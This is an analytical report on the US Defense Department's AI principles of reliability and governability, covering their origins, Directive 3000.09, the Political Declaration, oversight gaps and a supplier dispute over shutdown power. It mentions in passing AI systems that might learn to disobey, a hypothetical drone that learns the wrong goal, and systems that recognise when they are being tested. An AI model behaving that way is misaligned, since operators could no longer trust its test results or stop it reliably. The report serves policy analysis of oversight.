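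The Board also discussed risks well beyond malfunctions, including rivalry with authoritarian states, the difficulty of tracing an AI attack to its source, and the danger that countries would misread each other's signals. In footnote 85, it took seriously the possibility that AI systems might learn to disobey.

The Board questioned whether DoD should always want predictable machines. It said that to win in battle, DoD may need systems that deceive an enemy, and that AI "may excel by avoiding predictability". This is hard to reconcile with ordinary testing. If a drone surprises its commander with a new feint, the feint may be what she wanted or behavior that should trigger the off switch. The Board did not explain how an operator could tell the difference.

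### Harm without an accident

The Board relied on existing systems of accountability for deliberate wrongdoing, including military courts and state responsibility under international law. These systems act after the harm is done. AI may also make deliberate harm easier by replacing people who might object to it or report it. For example, if an officer needs 50 analysts to follow journalists, some of them may object or report it.

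The Board did notice one incentive that testing can't fix. The US government protects some defense suppliers from liability for harm their products do to others, and the Board thought this might encourage some contractors to take more risks. It considered the effect of such protection on AI worth studying, but didn't mention the issue in any of its twelve recommendations.

Lawful use of AI can still be wrong. Suppose a targeting program lets a unit carry out 50 strikes a week instead of five. Each strike has a one in ten chance of killing a civilian, and lawyers judge each one lawful. The expected number of civilian deaths rises from one every two weeks to five a week, although the program has made no mistakes. The Board did not define "unintended", so it's unclear whether these unwanted but foreseeable deaths count as "unintended harm".

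The Board's own example concerned privacy. It warned that AI could make it easier to combine large amounts of data about Americans, including data that intelligence agencies had collected incidentally, and that this might encourage broader collection. It asked DoD to balance that incentive against its commitment to collect only what it reasonably needs.

In April 2019, CNAS summarized an argument from *Foreign Affairs* that the real danger was the perception of an AI race, which would prompt every country to rush unsafe systems into use. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) denied that an AI arms race existed but warned that belief in one could lead competitors to cut corners on testing.

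The belief that a rival will field a weapon early can be enough to make a country skip further testing. For example, a country might be able to field a weapon now, with expected accident losses of 10, or test it for another year and cut those losses to 1. If it waits and its rival fields early, it also loses 15 from being behind, for a total of 16. A country that expects its rival to field early therefore does better by fielding now.

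| | Rival waits | Rival fields early |
|---|---|---|
| Country tests for another year | 1 | 16 |
| Country fields now | 10 | 10 |

If planners think the rival will field early with probability *p*, waiting has an expected loss of 1 + 15*p*. When *p* is above 60%, this exceeds 10, and they will skip the extra year of testing even if the rival has in fact decided to wait. An enforceable agreement with the rival would change their decision, as would a rule that DoD could not waive when it believed it was behind, but more skilled testers would not.

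The Board warned about time pressure, but in its primary document it also quoted Shanahan's fear of a future in which adversaries have "a fully AI-enabled force and we do not". The Board did not say how DoD should choose between testing for longer and keeping up with adversaries.

A system can learn the wrong goal even when its designers specified the right one. Suppose engineers train a drone to escort convoys, and in every training run the lead truck has an orange panel on its roof. The drone may learn to follow orange panels instead. It would pass every test in which the lead truck has one, but it would also escort any other vehicle with an orange panel. Its flying, navigation and tracking would all work, so an engineer looking for a malfunction would find none.

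Validation can in principle catch this, but only if a tester thinks to remove the panel. With a more capable system, the tester may not know which of thousands of regularities the system has learned to follow, and the system may recognize that it is being tested.

### Critics, defenders and the charge of ethics-washing

Lucy Suchman, the anthropologist who objected to the word "appropriate", had attended one of the Board's roundtables. She told the Associated Press in February 2020 that she worried the principles were "a bit of an ethics-washing project", according to PBS. Ethics-washing means using ethical language to deflect criticism without changing conduct. Shanahan welcomed the debate but said of the concerns, "sometimes I think the angst is a little hyped".

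Arms control advocates objected mainly that the principles regulated how AI weapons behave without limiting which ones DoD could build. A year before the vote, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had raised a broader issue in *The Cautious Path to Strategic Advantage* (2018), telling DoD and other militaries that they could move AI toward long-term peace and stability or quickly push it the other way.

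Defenders of the principles mostly praised them as a start. CNAS called them a milestone worth celebrating, but thought they would need strong leadership from the JAIC, support from senior officers and more technical experts inside DoD. Brookings saw them as a sign of good faith, and suggested that the Board or DoD approach the researchers and human rights groups who opposed military AI. It considered sorting uses of AI by risk one of the Board's most important recommendations.

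The Board avoided restrictions and set no thresholds in the principles, which gives the charge of ethics-washing some support. But organizations that only want good publicity don't usually admit that full testing may be impossible, or publish a contractor's finding that they are not equipped for the job. Whether the charge is fair depends mostly on whether the principles ever led DoD to change, delay or cancel a system.

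In *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) examined DoD's calls for research proposals from 2007 to 2023. They built a searchable collection of 7,187 documents and read three long-running programs closely. They found a recurring pattern, which they called the "one small problem" caveat, in which officials praise the progress of a military technology, admit that a problem remains, and use the problem to justify more research funding.

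The Board's recommendations fit this pattern in part. The Board described AI's unsolved safety problems and then asked DoD for research on security, reproducibility and safety. It proposed a Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative for the safety research, one of the three programs that Widder and colleagues read closely. This may have an innocent explanation, since research is the obvious response to an unsolved problem. It matters more whether DoD holds back the technology in the meantime. The Board did not ask for this in any of its twelve recommendations, although the supporting document contains a broad prohibition on harmful systems.

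Widder and colleagues did not investigate where the principles came from. They also described their analysis as indicative, and calls for proposals show what DoD hoped to fund rather than what it later used. Their study does suggest another way the accident framing could have lasted. Laboratories can turn an accident into a research project, which is much harder to do with an objection to a weapon's purpose.

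### How strong the causal case is

There is strong evidence that testing culture shaped the Board's remedies. The Board named DoD's testing tradition as its starting point, commissioned a review of it, and asked DoD to extend it. The evidence that testing culture also produced the accident framing is much weaker. Amodei and colleagues arrived at the same framing without any military background, and the OECD's member governments also arrived at it when they wrote principles for civilian AI. Testing culture therefore probably did not produce that framing.

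Comparing armed forces would be a good test of this, but there is little to compare. The Board wrote in 2019 that no other military had published its approach to ethical AI. NATO's 2021 principles repeat much of the American wording on governability, so they aren't an independent case.

Better evidence probably exists in DoD's files. The Board is a federal advisory committee, and American law opens many such committees' papers to the public, although the drafts of a subcommittee may be harder to obtain. The most useful records would be:

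- **Mattis's request of July 2018.** If he asked specifically for principles on reliability and control, the framing came from DoD before the Board consulted anyone.
- **The successive drafts.** These would show when "reliable" and "governable" first appeared, and whether earlier versions contained limits on weapons or more about wrong goals.
- **Records of the working group's 13 meetings.** They might show whether test officials or lawyers had more influence on the text.
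- **Comments from the generals, admirals and senior civilians who questioned the draft.** The Board did not publish what it changed after hearing them.

Historians can already use the transcripts of the two public listening sessions and the written comments. They could count how often people raised accidents, misuse and the purpose of weapons to see which concerns the Board took up and which it left out.

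Interviews could supply the missing reasons. Heather Roff, who wrote the text with the subcommittee, would be the best person to ask about passages that the Board removed. Amodei and Danzig could say whether they recognized their own arguments in the result. Shanahan might know why DoD replaced "robustness" with "effectiveness".

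## Did the two principles become binding rules?

The two principles became partly binding for weapons and have remained close to guidance for other military AI. The secretary of defense adopted them as policy in February 2020, with no penalty for ignoring them. In January 2023 DoD wrote them into Directive 3000.09, which every part of the department must follow but which covers only weapon systems. Since 2025 DoD's leaders have cut the independent testing office and prioritized speed, and President Trump has ordered a rewrite of the directive.

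How binding a rule is depends on who issued it. A secretary's policy binds DoD's staff, and the next secretary can cancel it. An act of Congress binds the secretary as well. A contract binds DoD and one supplier, and either can take the other to court. A government can ignore a non-binding international declaration, though that would somewhat damage its reputation.

### Adoption and the first orders

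Defense Secretary Mark Esper signed the memorandum adopting the principles on 21 February 2020, and the Department of Defense (DoD) announced it three days later. In the announcement, DoD made the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) the "focal point" for coordinating implementation of the principles. Dana Deasy, DoD's chief information officer, said his teams would use the principles to guide the testing and fielding of AI. DoD did not name an official who could block a system that failed to meet the principles, and it stated no consequence for programs that failed to meet them.

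The Next Web's *Pentagon unveils toothless ethical principles for using AI in war* (2020) complained that the proposals contained little detail about how DoD would apply them in battle. That was true of the announcement, but adoption turned outside advice into the secretary's policy. A manager who then bought a system with no way to shut it down was departing from that policy, even if nobody was responsible for checking.

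On 26 May 2021, Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks sent DoD's senior leaders a memorandum that repeated the 2020 wording of both principles and applied them to AI "of any scale", for both fighting and office work (Department of Defense, 2021). The memorandum set out six tenets of what DoD calls responsible AI: governance, warfighter trust, product and acquisition life cycle, requirements validation, a wider network of partners, and workforce.

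Two of the tenets bear directly on reliability and governability. Under the warfighter trust tenet, DoD was to build a testing framework that includes real-time monitoring, measures of an algorithm's confidence, and user feedback. Under requirements validation, officials were to write responsible AI into the requirements for new systems. The second matters because contractors build to a list of requirements and testers check against it. If the list leaves out a shutdown function, the contractor has no duty to supply one and testers may never look for one.

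Hicks also ordered DoD's main offices to send representatives, at the level of a colonel or the civilian equivalent, to a working council. The offices included that of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which was not on the Defense Innovation Board's published list for its own working group. The council had 150 days, until 23 October 2021, to finish a plan for putting the tenets into practice. DoD released the plan in June 2022, about eight months late.

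That plan, the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Implementation Pathway*, restated the five principles and turned the tenets into tasks for particular offices. It added no duty to make systems easy to stop beyond the 2020 clause. *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023) quotes the plan's request that staff consider the risks of AI from the start of a project while developing AI "at the pace the Department needs". That passage could be cited to support either more testing or an earlier release.

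A court-martial can convict service members who disobey a lawful order or regulation, but it may not be able to punish a breach of the principles. Under the manual for courts-martial, regulations that only give general guidelines may not be enforceable in this way, and "well-defined uses" is very general. A superior could still discipline a civilian manager or refuse to fund a program, but Hicks's memorandum required neither.

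### The directive of 2023

Hicks approved a new version of Directive 3000.09 on 25 January 2023. It grew from 15 pages to 24, according to Breaking Defense's *DoD's clarified AI policy flashes 'green light' for robotic weapons* (2023), and still did not forbid DoD from developing or using autonomous weapons. A new paragraph quotes all five of DoD's AI ethical principles and requires AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be consistent with them, which gave "reliable" and "governable" the force of a standing directive for the first time.

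The directive also contains more specific requirements than the principles do. A hypothetical loitering munition, which circles until it finds an enemy radar and then dives on it, would go through these steps:

1. The program office checks whether the weapon is exempt from senior review. This one chooses its own targets and isn't defending a base or a vehicle, so it is not.
2. Before formal development, three officials must approve it: the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They check that the design leaves room for human judgment, keeps attacks within the intended time and area, and accounts for risks to anything that isn't a target. They also want to see plans for testing and for following the AI principles.
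3. Engineers build the munition and test it against an enemy who adapts, looking for behavior that nobody anticipated.
4. Before the military can use it, the under secretary for acquisition takes the place of the research under secretary, and the three officials decide again. Operators must have clear procedures for deactivating its functions. The program must have a way of monitoring for changes in the weapon's surroundings, data and use, and must have shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behavior.
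5. If the Army later wants the munition to hunt missile launchers as well as radars, and the change falls outside the original approval, the reviews start again.

The directive's flow chart ends with an instruction for any weapon that fails the review: "Do not develop or field the system." None of the other documents has as clear a consequence.

The fourth step covers a part of governability that the Board mostly left to engineers. An off switch stops a malfunctioning munition but doesn't repair it, and the remaining 400 in the warehouse will have the same fault. The reviewers therefore have to consider how soon the Army could use those munitions again.

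Not every weapon has to go through the senior review. The Department of Defense kept the 2012 exemption for weapons that defend bases and crewed vehicles, and added a similar one for weapons that defend drones and other uncrewed craft. The deputy secretary can still waive the review in cases of urgent military need, but the waiver does not cover the separate testing rules.

A weapon's label offers another route around senior review, because whether it counts as semi-autonomous depends on how DoD intends it to work. Just Security, a journal of national security law, observed in July 2026 that some weapons can operate fully autonomously but count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. For example, the Army could buy the munition described above with a software setting that requires an operator to pick each radar. If the instructions tell troops never to change the setting,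 the munition may need no senior review. A commander would need approval before changing it, but the munition itself might not prevent the change.

DoD set no failure rate in the directive, but it ordered the research under secretary to oversee the establishment of "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy in weapons, and to work with DoD's chief AI office on "concrete, testable requirements" for the ethical principles. The Board's clause included neither. A testable requirement for the munition might be an unintended attack in no more than one of 1,000 flights, shown with 95% confidence. Showing that would take about 3,000 flights without such an attack. Without a figure like that, three officials decide what counts as sufficient confidence, and three others might judge the same evidence differently.

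The definition of failure partly indicates how they should decide. DoD explained that minimizing failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission, not avoiding all risk by never attacking. This position is reasonable for an armed force, and it resembles the older system safety standard, under which an acceptable risk is one that the responsible official accepts.

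Human Rights Watch (2023), which wants a treaty against such weapons, called the new directive an "inadequate response" that did not radically change the old one. It noted that as of 2019 no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review, and that in 2023 an official would not comment on individual systems. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether the review has stopped dangerous weapons, or whether program offices have designed weapons to avoid needing it.

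Like the 2012 version, the directive leaves out much military AI. Software that finds vehicles in drone video and recommends them to an officer is not a weapon, even if the officer then orders a strike. The two principles apply to that software through the memorandums of 2020 and 2021.

### The Political Declaration

On 16 February 2023, three weeks after the new directive took effect, the United States presented the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at a summit in The Hague. Three of the declaration's ten measures derive largely from the "reliable" and "governable" principles. Under these measures, states should give military AI explicit, well-defined uses, test its safety, security and effectiveness across its life cycle, and have safeguards against failure.

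Steene and Jenks reported that 32 states had endorsed it by 1 November 2023. Later that month, Vergun (2023) gave the number as 47 in *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*, an article for DoD's news service. Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024), a law firm's note, reported 54 when the endorsing states and others met in March 2024. They planned three working groups, led by Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States.

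The table compares what DoD and its partners wrote about stopping a system.

| Document | Wording on stopping a system | Whom it binds | If someone ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoD principles, February 2020 | "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior" | DoD staff, for all AI | No stated penalty |
| Hicks's memorandum, May 2021 | The same clause | All parts of DoD, for all AI | No stated penalty |
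| Implementation pathway, June 2022 | The same clause | The offices that received tasks | No stated penalty |
| Directive 3000.09, January 2023 | The same clause, plus "clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate system functions" | All parts of DoD, for weapons only | Officials can refuse to approve weapons that need senior review |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | "by disengaging or deactivating deployed systems, when such systems demonstrate unintended behavior" | No one, legally | Possible criticism from other states |

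The declaration looks closest to the 2020 clause, but it is weaker because it presents detection and deactivation only as examples. Under it, states should have appropriate safeguards, "such as" the ability to detect unintended consequences, and should be able to respond, "for example" by deactivating the system. A state could choose other safeguards and still follow the declaration.

Steene, who helped develop the declaration as a DoD policy adviser, and Jenks, an Army legal adviser, defended this flexibility. They argued that safeguards should be proportionate to the harm a failure could cause, since the declaration covers payroll software as well as weapons. Their example of a good safeguard is the automatic self-destruct system on a space rocket, which reacts faster than a person could. They therefore accepted, as the Board had in 2019, that it may be right to have one machine stop another.

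Directive 3000.09 comes nearer to what Danny Hillis had asked the Board for, because its extra clause gives trained operators a role. But the clause covers "system functions", not the whole weapon at every moment. A munition whose crew could turn off its target search before launch, but not afterwards, might well satisfy it. The safeguard is stronger for what DoD calls operator-supervised weapons, because by definition their operators must be able to intervene and end an attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

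### What became of the Board's recommendations

The Board's twelve recommendations are a useful measure of how much DoD put into practice. The table covers the seven most relevant to making the two principles work.

| Recommendation | What DoD did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Adopt the principles formally | Esper adopted them in 2020, with changes | Done |
| 2. Set up a DoD-wide steering committee on AI | Hicks created a working council of colonels and their equivalents in 2021 | Partly done, at a lower rank |
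| 4. Improve training | Hicks ordered a plan for developing staff | Started, but short of people |
| 7. Define benchmarks for reliability | The 2023 directive called for minimum thresholds for weapons | Ordered, with no public figures |
| 8. Strengthen testing | DoD issued a testing manual in 2024 and a guidebook in 2025 | Largely done on paper |
| 9. Develop a way to manage risk | DoD published a voluntary risk guide in 2023 | Partly done |
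| 10. Make sure the principles are put into practice | DoD created a small responsible AI office | Weak |

In four of the other five recommendations, the Board asked DoD to fund research or build up a field of AI engineering, and in the last it asked for a yearly conference on AI safety. The Board set no funding amounts or targets for the research, so almost any spending would count as progress.

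The best evidence on the tenth recommendation is GAO's review of ten AI projects, published on 14 October 2026. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), a public radio report, gives the main results. GAO surveyed one official for each project, and the projects included tools that identify targets automatically and process surveillance. Most teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the six tenets, but four of the ten officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with them, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment.

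The answer on monitoring is more worrying. Somebody has to be able to detect unintended behavior in a governable system, and if a project's own official doesn't know who will monitor the system, there may be nobody to turn it off. The answer on requirements is harder to interpret, because some projects were at an early stage and might still add what was missing.

Six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the systems in the field. Those six projects may be dangerous, or their teams may have looked harder for risks than the other four did.

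Ten projects are also a small sample of the more than 300 that DoD is building. Even if GAO had drawn them at random, four out of ten would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 12% to 74%. The survey is good evidence that nonalignment happens, but it doesn't show how common it is. The answers also came from people describing their own work.

In 2023, DoD authorized ten posts for its Responsible AI Division, which helps manage education on the guidelines, but only three were filled by February 2026. There were more than 300 projects, or over 100 for each staff member. GAO concluded that DoD was unlikely to fill the remaining posts. It recommended that DoD address the understaffing and clarify the responsibilities and meeting schedule of the office that oversees this work. KJZZ reported that DoD agreed.

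Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told radio reporters that projects could fall short of the tenets without consequences because the tenets are in "a memo" and "not a department instruction". DoD had signaled that its staff should follow them, but an instruction would have assigned duties and procedures that an inspector could check.

DoD has issued a binding rule for one use of AI. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction, effective 8 September 2026, for programmers who use AI to write military software. They must treat AI-generated code as unverified. A person must review and approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical or security-critical function, and teams must record which models they used. The instruction is far more specific than the tenets, but it deals with AI as a programmer's tool, so a project could follow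 all of it and still deploy a classifier that nobody monitors.

### Fewer testers and a new priority

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to cut its staff of 94 by about half, to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. Hegseth said a review had found redundant work that the law didn't require, and DoD expected to save more than $300 million a year.

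The order did not repeal any testing rule, and the services' own test organizations carry out the trials. But it reduced independent checking by leaving the director with the same duties and half the people to do them. Under the 2023 directive, the director must oversee standards for the operational testing of autonomous weapons, evaluate whether weapons under the office's oversight have met them, and set standards for collecting data once the weapons are in use.

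Congress could object, because the statute that created the office also requires it to have enough professional staff for its duties. But the statute gives no number, so a secretary's claim that 46 people are enough is hard to disprove until work is visibly late or missing. Fewer staff might be enough if the office really was duplicating the services' work. The case for cutting would be stronger if DoD were testing fewer new kinds of system, but it was testing more.

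A few months later, in January 2026, DoD merged the Board with the Defense Science Board, the older committee that had studied the Patriot shootdowns, to form a Science, Technology, and Innovation Board. The merger had no legal effect on the principles, which DoD had adopted in 2020, but the committee that wrote them no longer existed to follow up on its advice.

Also in January, Hegseth issued a new AI strategy for DoD, which the administration has also called the Department of War since September 2025. He wanted an "'AI-first' warfighting force across all components", according to KJZZ's quotation from the memorandum. His short passage on responsible AI is mainly about removing ideological bias from models and removing suppliers' limits on lawful military uses, and it doesn't discuss testing or shutting systems down. Elsewhere he argued that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh the risks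 of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not do quite what people want.

Hegseth did not cancel the 2020 principles or the 2021 tenets, and GAO's staff still treated the tenets as current in October. But a program manager with limited time would probably give more attention to the serving secretary's recent order to go faster than to a five-year-old memorandum in which a former deputy secretary told them to be careful.

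Continuing in the same direction, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026 to build and supply autonomous systems across the armed forces. He told troops that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it", according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*. Officials who agree have reason to see the directive's two rounds of senior review as part of the problem.

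### The order to rewrite Directive 3000.09

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 on the use of AI in national security. According to a summary in Small Wars Journal (2026), AI must be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and commanders at every level remain personally accountable. The memorandum gave DoD 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and requires it to review the directive every year, so that the use of autonomous weapons follows the chain of command.

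The memorandum uses the word "robust", although DoD had removed "robustness" from the Board's reliability principle in 2020. Its terms "steerable" and "controllable" are close to "governable". On paper, the president asked for at least as much as the two principles require. A presidential memorandum has more authority than one from a deputy secretary, but like the principles, it contains no test that a system must pass.

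Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, thought the speed of the directive's rewrite was itself a danger. In a letter to Hegseth, first reported by DefenseScoop (2026), Gallego (2026) praised the existing directive for ensuring that weapons work as expected, stay within a geographic area and "allow for termination". He asked what DoD would do if the new version sped up fielding, compressed testing, or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgment.

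Senator Ruben Gallego asked six questions and wanted answers by 26 June, according to his office. One was how DoD would prevent autonomous weapons from attacking American troops, as the Patriot did in 2003. Another was whether DoD had considered that an enemy might deliberately cause an accident with an autonomous weapon so that allied governments would withdraw permission for American bases and flights. Testing the weapon alone would probably not reveal this form of misuse, which looks like an accident.

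A rewrite could also improve the directive. Just Security argued that it needed tighter definitions rather than an overhaul, because the classification of some weapons depends only on how DoD says it will use them. DoD could close that gap by classifying weapons by what they can do, but this would send more of them to senior review and so fit poorly with an order to speed up.

NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* described the directive as the center of an argument in Washington over whether the government has adequate guardrails for using AI in bombing. DoD had until 3 September to update it. The update was still pending in late July, and it's unclear whether DoD met the deadline. Until a new version is public, the 2023 text is the best guide to what DoD requires.

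Congress has so far required DoD to disclose its decisions more than it has restricted them. Under the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2024, DoD must tell the defense committees within 30 days when it changes Directive 3000.09. The 2025 act requires yearly reports, through 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons DoD approves and deploys. It also established a US policy that AI should not compromise the principle that the use of nuclear weapons requires deliberate human action. The 2026 act requires DoD to report waivers of the directive's review.

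These provisions would let members of Congress learn whether the senior review exists mainly on paper, which Human Rights Watch could not find out in 2023. They don't make "reliable" or "governable" legal requirements. DoD could delete both words from the directive without breaking these acts, though it would have to notify Congress.

The two principles could still become binding. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reported a 2026 committee vote approving rules for AI and autonomous weapons. Those rules would become binding only if both houses passed them and the president signed them.

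### Who may stop a system that a company built?

The Board and DoD wrote the governable principle as if the people who operate a system were the only ones who could stop it. That was close to true of a missile. Much of the AI that DoD now buys comes from companies that train the model, update it and sometimes run it on their own computers, so they can limit or stop it too. They have three main ways of doing so:

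- They can prohibit certain uses in the contract.
- They can train the model to refuse some requests, or add filters that block them.
- They can withdraw access, or stop supplying updates.

In early 2026 DoD and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, fought over the first of these. Hegseth's January memorandum required suppliers to let DoD deploy their models for "any lawful use". Arms Control Today reported that Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. In February and March, DoD responded with what the magazine called "unprecedented coercive actions" against an American technology firm, including declaring Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which the company challenged in court.

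DoD officials said they did not want to use the models for either purpose, but objected to a supplier setting limits on lawful military operations. The argument has force. Elected officials and commanders, unlike the people who run a software company, answer for military decisions. If ten suppliers each wrote their own list of forbidden uses, a commander combining their products would have to know all ten. A restriction may also be ambiguous, and a commander might discover during a battle that the company interprets it differently.

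Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that current models were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons. This argument also has force, because the company knows things about its model that DoD may not, including where it fails and what it was never trained to do. On this view, the restriction describes the uses the product is suited for, much like a manufacturer's refusal to approve a truck tire for aircraft. The argument fits weapons better than surveillance. The company would object to surveillance even if a model were very reliable at it, so that objection is about purpose, like the one Google's employees made to Project Maven.

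A contract that permits "any lawful use" of a model is in tension with DoD's own reliability principle, which calls for "explicit, well-defined uses". Steene and Jenks wrote that the less well-defined the use, the greater the chance of unintended results. The two can be reconciled, because such a contract doesn't oblige DoD to use the model in every lawful way, and program offices could still define and test each use separately. But that depends on the offices doing this work, and GAO found that some were not. A restriction set by the supplier would have applied even when offices did not do it.

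The June memorandum dealt with a supplier's power to stop a system after DoD has started using it. Contracts must prevent companies from "disabling or degrading mission-critical systems" without federal approval, according to Small Wars Journal's summary. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act contrary to the policy, and waivers can last at most a year.

The reason for this rule is that if a company can switch off the software that directs an air defense battery, so can a hacker who breaks into the company or a foreign government that pressures its staff. A shutdown at the wrong moment would be the kind of harm to DoD's operations that the Board included in its definition. The governable principle gives DoD the duty to be able to stop its systems, but does not address whether suppliers should have the same power.

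The rule could also delay a shutdown that everyone would want. Suppose a company discovers at midnight that someone has tampered with the latest update to its model, so that it now labels some ambulances as military trucks. The company can see the fault and DoD can't, but the company needs approval before it disables anything. If approval takes eight hours and thirty headquarters each rely on five labels an hour, officers will act on 1,200 more labels before the shutdown. The contract could reduce the damage by naming an officer who is on duty at all hours, setting a time limit for a decision, and letting the company warn every user immediately without touching the system.
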